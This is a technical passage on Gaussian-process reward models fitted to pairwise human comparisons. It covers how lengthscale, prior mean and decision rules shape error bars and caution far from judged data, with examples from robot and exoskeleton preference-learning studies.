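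Comparisons make this estimation harder. Their marginal likelihood is a product of probit factors averaged over the prior, and this average has no simple formula. Comparisons also cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the scale of the noise, because doubling both leaves every probit probability unchanged. Benavoli and Azzimonti set the prior variance to 1 for a similar reason when they model perfectly consistent answers. In Alice's example, they fix the lengthscale at 1.5 degrees rather than estimating it from her 19 answers.

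The only evidence about the lengthscale is whether answers about similar pairs agree. A single comparison provides none, because if the prior mean is zero, A beats B with probability one half under every kernel. Suppose A and B are unrelated, and someone prefers A to B and then compares C, which resembles A, with D, which resembles B. If the lengthscale is so long that C is equivalent to A and D to B, the answers will agree with probability 2/3 at σ = 1. If it is so short that all four options are unrelated, they will agree with probability 1/2. One agreement thus favours the longer lengthscale by odds of only 4 to 3. Even distinguishing these two extremes with odds of 20 to 1 would typically take about 50 separate tests, or 100 comparisons. With σ = 0.1, it would take about six tests.

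Even numerical scores can leave the lengthscale unclear. In *Optimizing Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters*, Betancourt (2017) maximised the marginal likelihood on a small simulated dataset from two random starting points. One search found a lengthscale of 0.33 and a noise standard deviation of 0.20, the other 0.23 and 1.82, and both overfitted. Penalising short lengthscales made the result reproducible, with a lengthscale of 3.5, but the fitted function was nearly flat, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and almost all the variation in the data was attributed to noise. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describes such competing peaks of the marginal likelihood as different interpretations of the same data.

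Noise also weakens the upper limit on the lengthscale. In a 2016 post to the mailing list of the statistical software Stan, Aki Vehtari told a user whose data had more noise than signal that only the prior was likely to keep the lengthscale from growing too long. Human comparisons are often noisy enough for this to matter. Averaging over all plausible lengthscales, instead of picking one, does not fully solve the problem, because the average depends on the prior for the lengthscale. *Bayesian Inference of Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters*, the sequel to Betancourt's study, reports that a naive version of this averaging did no better than maximising the marginal likelihood.

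The data give no information about the lengthscale of a feature that never varied among the judged options. All the differences in that feature are zero, so changing its lengthscale leaves the kernel matrix, and therefore the marginal likelihood, unchanged. If an agent later changes that feature, the error bar will depend on a lengthscale set only by the prior or by the optimizer's starting value.

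### What a wrong lengthscale costs

The consequences of a wrong lengthscale depend on whether it is too long or too short. Suppose the reward varies with an RBF lengthscale of 1 and a variance of 1, and someone reports one reward exactly. At a distance of 2 from that point, a model with the correct lengthscale predicts a standard deviation of 0.99, which matches its typical error. A model with a lengthscale of 3 predicts a standard deviation of 0.60, but its actual errors have a standard deviation of 1.19. Ignoring the report and predicting zero would reduce that to 1. An optimiser can exploit such a model, because some of the options the model overrates will also have narrow error bars.

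A lengthscale of 1/3 makes the model generalise too little. At a distance of 0.5, this model has a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 0.47 for the correct model. Its actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.73, so it is less accurate than the correct model, and its error bars are still too wide. They are also nearly as wide for options only slightly different from the judged ones as for options completely unlike them. Collecting more comparisons fixes this, but the number needed rises quickly with the number of features. If every lengthscale is halved, covering the same region takes about twice as many judged options with one feature and 16 times as many with four.

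A single lengthscale may not suit the whole feature space, but the RBF and Matérn kernels apply the same one throughout because they depend only on the difference between two inputs. For a car, the reward may hardly change as the gap to another vehicle falls from 40 metres to 20, then drop steeply over the last two metres. A model fitted to comparisons among safe drives would favour a long lengthscale, which would make it overconfident about near-collisions. Rasmussen and Williams describe kernels whose lengthscale varies with the input, but using one here requires knowing that the lengthscale is shorter near collisions, or learning this from comparisons in that region.

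### Distances in many dimensions

With many features, distance becomes less informative. If each of d features is an independent random number between −1 and 1, the squared distance between two options is a sum of d terms, so its average grows in proportion to d while its spread grows only as √d. Distances between random options vary by about 30% around their average when d is 4, by 6% when d is 100 and by 1% when d is 4,000, at which point an option's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other option.

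A lengthscale that works for a few features is too short for 100. With ℓ = 1, the RBF correlation between two options at a typical distance is 0.26 for four features and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100, so a judgement about one option has practically no effect on the predictions for others. Maximising the marginal likelihood may not correct this. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier et al., 2025) shows that when the search starts from a short lengthscale, the gradient of the marginal likelihood vanishes and the lengthscale stays where it began. The gradient vanishes because all the correlations are practically zero and remain so when the lengthscale increases slightly.

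The usual remedy is to make the lengthscale grow with √d. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, build this growth into the lengthscale's prior. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, start the search for the lengthscale at a multiple of √d, and the gradients no longer vanished in their experiments. Both papers concern Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, and uses a Gaussian process to choose each new evaluation. Standard Gaussian processes performed far better at this task with the longer lengthscales.

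Longer lengthscales restore generalisation, but they do not make random options easier to tell apart. In the example with 100 independent features, setting ℓ = √d gives nearly every pair of options a correlation between 0.66 and 0.78. Each new random option is about equally similar to all the judged ones, so the error bars hardly vary from one new option to another. Real features are usually correlated, so options vary along fewer independent directions than there are features, and the distances between them are more informative.

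Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, took the preference for smooth functions to its limit by using a linear kernel. An ordinary linear kernel failed on many of their problems. Its mean and variance both increase away from the centre of the search space, so the search kept choosing points at the edge, often in the corners. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre, the linear kernel matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations.

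That success is little evidence that a linear reward model would have trustworthy error bars. When Doumont and colleagues trained the models on 400 points spread evenly over the search space and tested them on 100 others, the RBF kernel generally predicted better than either linear version. Bayesian optimisation also evaluates the true function at every point it chooses, so a bad extrapolation wastes one evaluation and then improves the model, whereas a fixed reward model is not corrected while an agent optimises it.

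### The work done by hand-chosen features

Robotics researchers avoid much of this difficulty by describing each trajectory with a few well-chosen numbers. Bıyık assumes a small number of features for computational reasons, and considers this a milder assumption than a linear reward. In his mini-golf task, a robot arm hits a ball towards eight targets with different rewards. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, to express every possible ranking of the targets, but the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

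Those two features also make the kernel's assumption reasonable. Shots with nearly the same speed and angle land close together, so they usually earn similar rewards. A list of the arm's joint positions at every moment would be a much worse input, because two different swings that sent the ball to the same place could be far apart in the input space. The model would then learn little about one from a judgement of the other.

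Raw distances have the same problem with text. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue that the distance between two sentences should reflect their difference in meaning, not the number of word edits between them. "Take two tablets a day" is one word away from "take twelve tablets a day", but the two should receive very different rewards. Liu and colleagues add that Gaussian processes with common kernels tend to generalise poorly on high-dimensional data because the kernels cannot adapt to the data's underlying structure.

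Choosing features by hand also determines which differences between trajectories can affect the model's predictions. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it an infinite lengthscale, because no change in it can widen the error bar. None of the four features for Bıyık's simulated car describes pedestrians. If a pedestrian stepped into the road, a trajectory that passed within centimetres of them could have the same features, expected reward and standard deviation as one on an empty road.

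## Return to the prior and whether it makes an agent cautious

An informal argument connects a Gaussian process's error bars to safe behaviour:

- Far from the judged examples, the model is uncertain about the reward.
- The agent has access to this uncertainty when it chooses what to do.
- Therefore the agent avoids unfamiliar behaviour.

The claim about the model holds for the RBF and Matérn kernels but can fail for a linear one. The claim about access depends on how a developer connects the model to the agent. A planner that receives only one score per trajectory has no access to the standard deviation. Bıyık uses the variance to choose the next question to ask the person.

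Even when both claims are true, the conclusion does not follow. A standard deviation measures how far the reward may lie from its expected value in either direction. A large standard deviation makes an option less attractive only if the decision rule penalizes uncertainty.

### A known loser against an unseen option

In the one-comparison example with σ = 1, someone has judged A better than B, and nobody has judged C. The expected rewards are 0.40 for A, −0.40 for B and 0 for C, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.92 and 1. The table scores the three options under three rules. The lower confidence bound subtracts k standard deviations from the expected reward, and the upper confidence bound adds them, with k = 1 here.

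| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound | −0.52 | −1.32 | −1.00 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.32 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

All three rules choose A. If A is unavailable, all three choose C, the option nobody has judged, over B. This is sensible under the model's assumptions, because B's loss is evidence that B is below average and there is no such evidence about C. The probability that C's reward is higher than B's is 0.62.

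The lower confidence bound changes so little because one noisy answer narrows B's error bar by only 8%. B and C receive nearly the same penalty, so their expected rewards determine the order. B overtakes C only when k exceeds 4.8.

Subtracting uncertainty works as intended when a familiar option is both good and well measured. In the earlier example with an RBF kernel, 99 numerical reports at x = 1 averaged 1. The lower confidence bound is 0.89 there and −1 at x = 5, so the agent stays near the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward can fail, while one that maximises a pessimistic estimate achieves a near-optimal rate if the comparisons cover good behaviour well enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*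 (2025) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n sampling, and its guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the best answers. Neither result implies that an unfamiliar option should rank below every familiar one.

Adding uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it can also be useful. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus while it is still collecting comparisons. Trying an uncertain answer is worthwhile at that stage because someone will judge it, and the judgement improves the next estimate.

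Some rules do not always penalise uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides the expected value by 1 plus a multiple of the uncertainty, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones towards zero. With a multiple of 1, B's score would rise from −0.40 to −0.21, and greater uncertainty would raise it further. Rewards learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so the same uncertainty could raise or lower an option's score depending on where the zero is set.

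### Two derivations with opposite signs

Hahami and colleagues derive both a bonus and a penalty from the same setup. They replace the reward model's single score for each answer with a probability distribution over its reward r, with mean μ and variance σ². They then ask which number, the effective reward, should be used in place of r when training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy.

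One derivation is Bayesian. It introduces a yes-or-no event, "this answer is optimal", and gives it probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r, after shifting the rewards so that none exceeds zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives

effective reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

which equals μ + σ²/2β when the distribution is Gaussian. The variance has a plus sign because the exponential gives high possible rewards more weight than low ones.

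The other derivation is robust optimisation. An imagined adversary replaces the reward distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best move shifts probability towards low rewards, which gives

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

or μ − σ²/2β in the Gaussian case. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version against reward hacking. Both derivations use the same distribution, so the sign comes from the developer's aim and not from the comparisons.

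With β = 1, the robust formula gives A −0.02, C −0.50 and B −0.82. The Bayesian formula gives A 0.82, C 0.50 and B 0.02. C again scores higher than B under both, and the robust formula ranks B above C only when β is below 0.2.

The robust formula also unifies several earlier rules for ensembles. It approaches the average of the members' scores as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. In between, if the scores are Gaussian, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. Earlier work tuned that multiple by hand, whereas Hahami and colleagues propose 1/(2β) as a default. Their default uses the same β to limit the policy's movement and to limit the adversary, though they acknowledge that the two values need not be equal. The default also requires a reliable variance estimate, and with five ensemble members the estimate has a relative error of about 71%. A Gaussian process computes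 its variance directly, without that sampling error, but the result still depends on the kernel and lengthscale.

### The prior mean

C's expected reward of 0 comes entirely from the prior. A developer might reasonably expect options unlike the judged ones to be worse, as garbled text usually is. If C has a prior mean of −1 while A and B keep a prior mean of 0, C scores −1 in expected reward and −2 on the lower confidence bound, so B ranks above C under both rules. Expected reward alone ranks B above C whenever C's prior mean is below −0.40.

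In Bayesian optimisation, the prior mean strongly affects the search. *What do you Mean?* (2020) compares eight choices of mean function on ten synthetic problems and two real ones. On the synthetic problems with five or more dimensions, the best choice was consistently a constant equal to the worst value observed so far. The paper attributes this to a low mean keeping the search near points already known to be good. *Stoichiometric growth of SrTiO3 films via Bayesian optimization with adaptive prior mean* (2023), a study of crystal growth, tests a higher mean. Raising it from 0 to about 0.2 on a test function increased the predictions in unexplored regions and led the search to other peaks, at the risk of unnecessary exploration.

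Both studies use observed numerical values, which fix the level of reward in the familiar region, but comparisons do not fix that level. If every option in the example has a prior mean of −1, the expected rewards become −0.60 for A, −1.40 for B and −1.00 for C, in the same order as before. A low constant mean therefore has no effect on an agent that learns rewards only from comparisons. To have an effect, the mean has to be lower for unfamiliar options than for familiar ones.

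Bıyık's anchor offers one way to do this. Fixing the reward at zero at a point a, while giving the process a prior mean of −1, makes the expected reward of x before any comparison

−(1 − k(x, a))

This is close to 0 near the anchor and close to −1 far from it. Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with the anchor and 0.64 with each other, and C is uncorrelated with A, B and the anchor. A and B start at −0.20 and C at −1. After A beats B, B falls to −0.37, still well above C. Using this anchor assumes that the behaviour at a is one prior standard deviation better than a typical unfamiliar one, so it does more than set the zero point.

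An agent's caution therefore depends on the prior mean and the decision rule as well as on the variance. Having the mean return to its prior provides some protection by itself. A neural network might extrapolate a trend and give a strange answer a score of 5, but a Gaussian process with a local kernel and a prior mean of 0 gives it an expected reward of 0. An agent that maximises expected reward then prefers any familiar option whose estimated reward is above 0.

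### Saturation

Once the variance has returned to its prior value, moving further from the data cannot increase it. The slope of the standard deviation determines how strongly an uncertainty penalty pulls an optimiser back towards the data. Suppose someone reports one reward exactly, the kernel is an RBF and the prior variance is 1. The slope is then 0.46 per lengthscale at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.0004 at three and less than a billionth at five.

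An agent that is already far from the training data gets no useful gradient from the penalty, because small steps in any direction leave its low score unchanged. The penalty is also the same for a somewhat unusual summary and complete gibberish if both are several lengthscales from every judged summary. If all the candidates in best-of-n sampling are that far away, they all score μ₀ − kσ₀ (the prior mean minus k prior standard deviations), so the choice among them is arbitrary.

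The penalty also has a ceiling, kσ₀. This matters when a developer adds another term to the learned reward, such as a hand-written bonus for speed. If unfamiliar behaviour brings a bonus large enough to outweigh both the maximum penalty and the learned reward the agent gives up, the penalty won't deter the agent, however far it moves from the data.

*Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2023), a study of models that predict how atoms interact, compares a Gaussian process's uncertainty with the distance to the nearest training example in a network's internal representation. The uncertainty levels off beyond the Gaussian process's largest lengthscale, while the distance keeps rising. A penalty proportional to distance would therefore keep giving an agent a reason to stay near the data, but the developer would have to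 choose how to convert distance into reward, since there is no natural conversion.

Uncertainty that keeps growing is not enough to make an agent cautious either. In the earlier linear example, 99 reports with an average of 1 at x = 1 give an expected reward of 0.99x and a standard deviation of 0.1x. The lower confidence bound with k = 1 is 0.89x, which rises without limit. The agent would keep increasing x unless k were at least 9.9.

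### Is uncertainty about a single reward meaningful?

Every rule so far uses the uncertainty of a single option's reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that this uncertainty is ill-defined when the data are comparisons. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, so even unlimited data cannot determine that constant. High variance across an ensemble may therefore mean only that its members settled on different constants. Xu and colleagues also argue that this ambiguity makes it difficult to choose a prior for a reward model. They instead fit a preference model and measure its uncertainty about pairs of responses.

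A Gaussian process answers part of this objection, because its prior constrains the overall level of the rewards and so gives each one a definite posterior distribution. But even if people compared A and B without limit, so that the difference between them became known exactly, the standard deviation of each reward would fall only to 0.71. If A's true lead over B is 0.80, B's lower confidence bound would then be −0.40 − 0.71 = −1.11, still below C's −1.00. The agent would be penalising B for uncertainty that no further comparison with A could reduce.

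The corresponding remedy for ensembles is a regulariser. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced theirs because the minimum or median of several models' scores is meaningless if each model adds its own constant to its scores. If one of two models scores every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the other, the minimum nearly always comes from the lower-scoring model, so the ensemble protects little better than that model alone. The regulariser makes the models' scores comparable but provides no new evidence about the overall level of reward.

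Two published formulas show how much an error bar can depend on such choices. Both apply to a reward model that is linear in a network's final internal representation, and both have the form √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where z represents one answer. *RewardUQ* builds the matrix M from the differences between the two answers in each comparison. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) builds it from the chosen and rejected answers separately.

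The table gives the standard deviations after 99 identical comparisons, with a regulariser of 1 and no other scaling. In each comparison, one feature depends only on the prompt and equals 1 for both answers, and a second feature equals 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser.

| Quantity | M from differences | M from separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the losing answer | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Lead of the winner over the loser | 0.10 | 0.14 |

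The two formulas give uncertainties that differ tenfold for a single reward but by much less for the difference between two rewards. If M is built from separate answers, the prompt feature counts as well observed, even though its effect cancels in every comparison. Xu and colleagues are right that the error bar on a single reward needs careful interpretation, but the uncertainty about the difference is still meaningful.

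It also matters whether the penalty uses the variance or the standard deviation. Suppose two answers to the same prompt have reward variances of 0.09 and 0.36, and the same unknown constant, independent of both rewards and with variance 4, is added to each. A variance penalty rises by the same amount for both answers, so the gap between them is unchanged. With a standard-deviation penalty, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07, so the penalty separates the well-understood answer from the uncertain one much less.

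### Uncertainty about a difference

An unknown constant added to both rewards does not affect the variance of their difference, Var r(x) + Var r(y) − 2 Cov(r(x), r(y)). If the constant has variance V and is independent of both rewards, it adds V to each variance and V to the covariance, so these terms cancel. Leaving out the covariance would leave 2V in the result.

The covariance also matters when two options are similar. Suppose two nearly identical answers have expected rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the rewards have a correlation of 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.32, so the first answer leads by more than three standard deviations. Treating the rewards as independent gives a standard deviation of 1.41, which makes the same lead look doubtful. *RewardUQ* makes a related simplification by computing its bounds on preference probabilities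 from separate intervals for the two answers. It counts a prediction as confident only when those intervals do not overlap. In this example, intervals of one standard deviation run from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1, so the prediction would count as unconfident.

A cautious agent can use differences in reward by comparing every option with a reference. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an uncertainty measured relative to a reference vector and explains that this suits preference data. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reward of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, partly to keep the method from becoming too pessimistic. Their penalty then depends on the uncertainty of the average difference in reward between the policy's responses and the reference responses.

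The choice of reference can determine the result. For the earlier single comparison between A and B, the table gives the lower confidence bound, with k = 1, on each option's lead over a reference.

| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.97 | −1.76 |
| B | −0.37 | 0 | −0.96 |
| C | −0.96 | −1.76 | 0 |

The agent chooses whichever option serves as the reference, because that option's reward relative to itself is exactly zero, with no uncertainty. It therefore keeps choosing B, the known loser, if B is the reference, and chooses C, which nobody has judged, if C is the reference.

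The reference should therefore be a behaviour that people already find acceptable, and A is the natural choice here. After unlimited comparisons between A and B, where A's true lead is 0.80, the bound relative to A is −0.80 for B and −1.62 for C. B now ranks above the unseen option C, but it did not when the agent penalised each reward separately.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, met the same difficulties with a robot whose designer had written a reward function by hand. The designer expects the robot to cross dirt and grass on its way to a target and forgets that it might meet lava. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the maps the designer had in mind. For a possible true reward w, it assumes

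P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(c · expected value, under w, of the behaviour it produces on the training maps)

where c expresses how competent the designer is. No training map contains lava, so the written reward is no more probable under one lava weight than another. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior.

According to an appendix to the paper, maximising expected reward would waste this uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with the average reward function. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines several hand-written rewards, nevertheless plans this way. In one of the lava experiments, the written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. If the posterior averages matched those values and the average for lava were 0, a robot maximising expected reward would prefer lava to grass, just as the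 agent in the earlier example prefers C to B.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible reward functions from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst-case reward is highest. The robot can take the minimum once over the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Separate minimums are more conservative, since the worst case at each step can come from a different reward function, and they were substantially more robust in the tests. The researchers suggest this is because, with separate minimums, only one draw has to give a low reward to any given terrain, whereas a whole-trajectory minimum needs a single draw that gives a low reward to every terrain.

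For language models, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the whole policy under a single worst-case reward function, and prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately for its uncertainty. Suppose the reward is wx, where w is uncertain with standard deviation 1, and the policy produces answers with x = 1 and x = −1 equally often. Each answer's reward has a standard deviation of 1, but the policy's average reward is zero whatever w is, so separate penalties would include uncertainty that cancels out in the average.

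Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting every feature by a constant can change which trajectory the planner chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. The first sets the starting state to zero, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. The second sets the average features from the training maps to zero, so the robot falls back on behaving much as it did on those maps. The third adjusts for the total reward available on a map. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

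In the main experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot using inverse reward design entered it much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when the inputs were 50 raw features with no indicator for lava. The task became much harder when a classifier first assigned each cell to one of the known terrain types, because a lava cell could then look like a target and the planner had no way to tell that it was unfamiliar.

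### The price of caution

The robot that avoids lava also avoids good things it has never seen, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the one-comparison example, C's true reward exceeds A's with probability 0.385, yet an agent using the lower confidence bound chooses A every time. If nobody supplies another comparison, C's score never changes, no matter how good C is.

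The loss is largest where the reward would have generalised. In the earlier example of the delivery robot's fuel, a linear model can correctly recommend a route longer than any people judged, while a local kernel with an uncertainty penalty rejects it. On an unfamiliar topic, an ordinary reward model may still score the better of two answers higher, while a saturated Gaussian process gives both the same score.

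Singha's experiments show how much reward a cautious agent can lose. The agents moved through a 10 × 10 grid containing a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a misleading reward. Uncertainty came from disagreement among value estimates and among simulated annotators, not from a Gaussian process. Over the last 100 episodes, trap visits fell from about 4,290 for a standard agent to 274 for the cautious one, while mean reward fell from 166 to 1.23. Singha describes the low reward as intentional because the agent gives up the trap rewards. But 1.23 is far below the value of the goal, so avoiding traps does not fully explain it. The size of the safety gain is also uncertain, since another comparison in the paper, on a grid of the same size, found 10 trap visits against 141.

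Asking the designer more questions can make the caution temporary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up queries to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with repeated queries about the environments the agent meets in deployment, including ones with new features. The planner uses either the worst sampled reward in each state or the average minus a multiple of the variance, and the answers are used to update the reward distribution before the next batch of environments. Liampas still observed a side effect of cautious planning that he calls "blindness to success", and suggests using more sophisticated planners to reduce it.

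A single well-chosen comparison can be enough to change the cautious agent's choice. If someone compared C with A, C would win with probability 0.42. That win would raise C's lower confidence bound from −1.00 to −0.43 and lower A's from −0.52 to −0.84, so the agent would switch to C.

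## Gaussian-process rewards in robotics: evidence and computing cost

Asking people more questions can make an agent's caution temporary, but people tire quickly, so the choice of questions matters. High uncertainty about a pair of trajectories is a reason to ask about that pair, because a person's comparison can reduce the uncertainty.

### Choosing the next question

Bıyık shows the pair with the highest expected information gain:

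information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H stands for entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. If one option wins with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-option answer is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. H(answer) is the entropy of the model's prediction, which includes its uncertainty about the reward. E[H(answer | r)] is the entropy the answer would have if a given reward function r were correct, averaged over the plausible reward functions. Subtracting this average from H(answer) removes the noise in people's answers and leaves the epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

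In the earlier examples, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two beach summaries and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the gymnastics summary, where the plausible functions predict either 0.95 or 0.05. Only the question about the gymnastics summary is therefore worth asking.

Comparing an option with itself also scores zero. The two rewards are equal under every reward function, so both entropies are exactly 1 bit. Information gain is never negative, so no question can score lower. Ranking questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would put this useless question first. Bıyık notes that volume removal, an earlier criterion for linear rewards, can also select it.

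For a Gaussian process, the gain depends on the expected lead Δ of one option over the other, the epistemic variance v of that lead, and the noise σ. With c = πσ² ln 2,

H(answer) = h(Φ(Δ / √(2σ² + v)))

E[H(answer | r)] ≈ √(c / (c + v)) · exp(−Δ² / (2(c + v)))

The formula printed in Bıyık's paper has c/2 where it should have c, so it understates the noise in people's answers. When the rewards of two options are known exactly and differ by σ, the printed formula gives an information gain of 0.16 bits, though the correct value is zero. It still gives zero for identical options.

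The table applies the criterion to the earlier one-comparison example, where σ = 1 and someone has preferred A to B.

| Next question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy given the reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C against a near-copy of C (correlation 0.95) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A against B again | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| A against C | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
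| C against another unjudged, unrelated option | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The criterion favours options that nobody has judged, whether or not they are likely to be good. Like the uncertainty penalty, it also saturates. Under a local kernel, any two options far from the data and from each other score 0.28 bits, whether the pair is promising or absurd.

### Driver, Tosser and mini-golf

Bıyık tested the method on two simulated tasks. In Driver, another car cuts in front of the robot's car, and the four features listed earlier describe each trajectory. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and the features are the capsule's greatest horizontal range and its number of flips. A simulated person answered up to 200 questions based on a hidden reward, with probit noise. The reward was either linear or quadratic in the features. Each experiment ran five times with different random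 coefficients.

When the hidden reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned it better than a linear model that also chose its questions by information gain. The linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs, depending on how well a linear function fit the hidden reward. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. In both tasks, the Gaussian process learned faster from information-gain questions than from random ones.

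The training and test trajectories were both generated from sequences of random actions. Most of these trajectories are uninteresting because the car shuffles back and forth or the robot misses the capsule. Bıyık therefore used Poisson-disk sampling, which rejects a trajectory if its features are too close to those of one already selected. He warns that if there are too many test trajectories, most will again be uninteresting, and random questions can then appear to work as well as deliberately chosen ones, or better.

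The spacing gives rare behaviour more weight, but it cannot add behaviour that random actions almost never produce. A planner that maximises the learned reward can find such behaviour. The simulations therefore did not test the predictions or the error bars far from the data.

In the mini-golf study, ten people taught a real robot arm which of eight targets to aim for. Each person gave each target a different score from 2 to 9, which the robot did not know, and answered 50 questions. Three learners each received 15 of the answers. The other five answers, which were about random pairs, formed the test set. The robot then played the shot that maximised each learned reward, and the person rated the shot from 1 to 9.

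| Learner | Test accuracy (± standard error) | Rating of the final shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

Bıyık reports that the Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). The accuracy result is based on only 50 test answers. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 37 of them correctly, and each alternative predicted 31.

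The ratings are more informative because they measure what the robot did with the learned reward. Much of the linear model's deficit comes from its features, because a linear function of speed and angle always peaks near a corner of the range and cannot favour a target in the middle. The gap between 6.9 and 5.1 measures the benefit of choosing questions by uncertainty, since those two learners differ only in their questions. The study did not test caution, because neither learner used its standard deviation to choose the final shot and, with only two features, 30 judged shots leave an optimiser few unfamiliar regions to exploit.

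### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a wearable robot that moves or assists the legs. Nobody has a formula for comfort, and each trial takes the wearer's time and effort, so several groups have fitted Gaussian processes to wearers' comparisons.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), three people tried gaits with 15 step lengths, across 20 trials each. After each trial they compared gaits and could also suggest a change. Each person's later blind ranking of gaits matched the model's.

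Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the approach to six features, including step length, step duration and pelvis tilt. They chose gaits by Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function at random from the posterior and tries the gait that maximises it. Uncertain gaits get tried because they sometimes have a high reward in these draws. After 30 trials, each of six users compared the learned gait, which had the highest expected reward, with four random gaits. Users preferred the learned gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons, though one user preferred it in only one of four.

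A search for the best gait provides little data about the rest of the range. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted a map of the whole range, so they chose gaits by information gain. Because that criterion ignores comfort, they also needed a way to avoid unpleasant gaits. Users labelled each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could compare it with the previous one. The algorithm considered only gaits for which

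expected reward + λ × standard deviation > threshold for "very bad"

The human trials used λ = 0.45, so uncertainty counted in a gait's favour. Li and colleagues accepted this because an occasional uncomfortable gait is tolerable, but methods for avoiding catastrophes use a negative λ. In simulations, lowering λ reduced the number of very bad options tried. At λ = −0.45, the model predicted preferences among the acceptable options about as well as it did when sampling was unrestricted. This is direct evidence that a learned standard deviation can help avoid bad behaviour, although the simulated rewards were smooth functions of three features.

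Three people each walked with 30 of the 1,750 possible gaits, which varied in four features. They then tried ten new gaits to test the model's predictions. Most predicted labels were within one category of the user's own. That standard is lenient, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it unless the user answered "very bad". The test also left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so it could not show how often those predictions were right.

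*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which adjusts the torque that an exoskeleton applies at the hip. Six numbers describe the torque curve over a stride. The system uses Bıyık's anchored kernel, with the starting settings as the anchor. It picks both options in each comparison by upper confidence bound, with a larger uncertainty bonus for one so that it explores more. After 20 comparisons, five participants chose the learned curve over random ones 90.7% of the time. The precision of that figure is unclear because the paper gives the number of these test comparisons per session as two in one place and five in another. Participants chose the learned curve less reliably when the random one resembled it.

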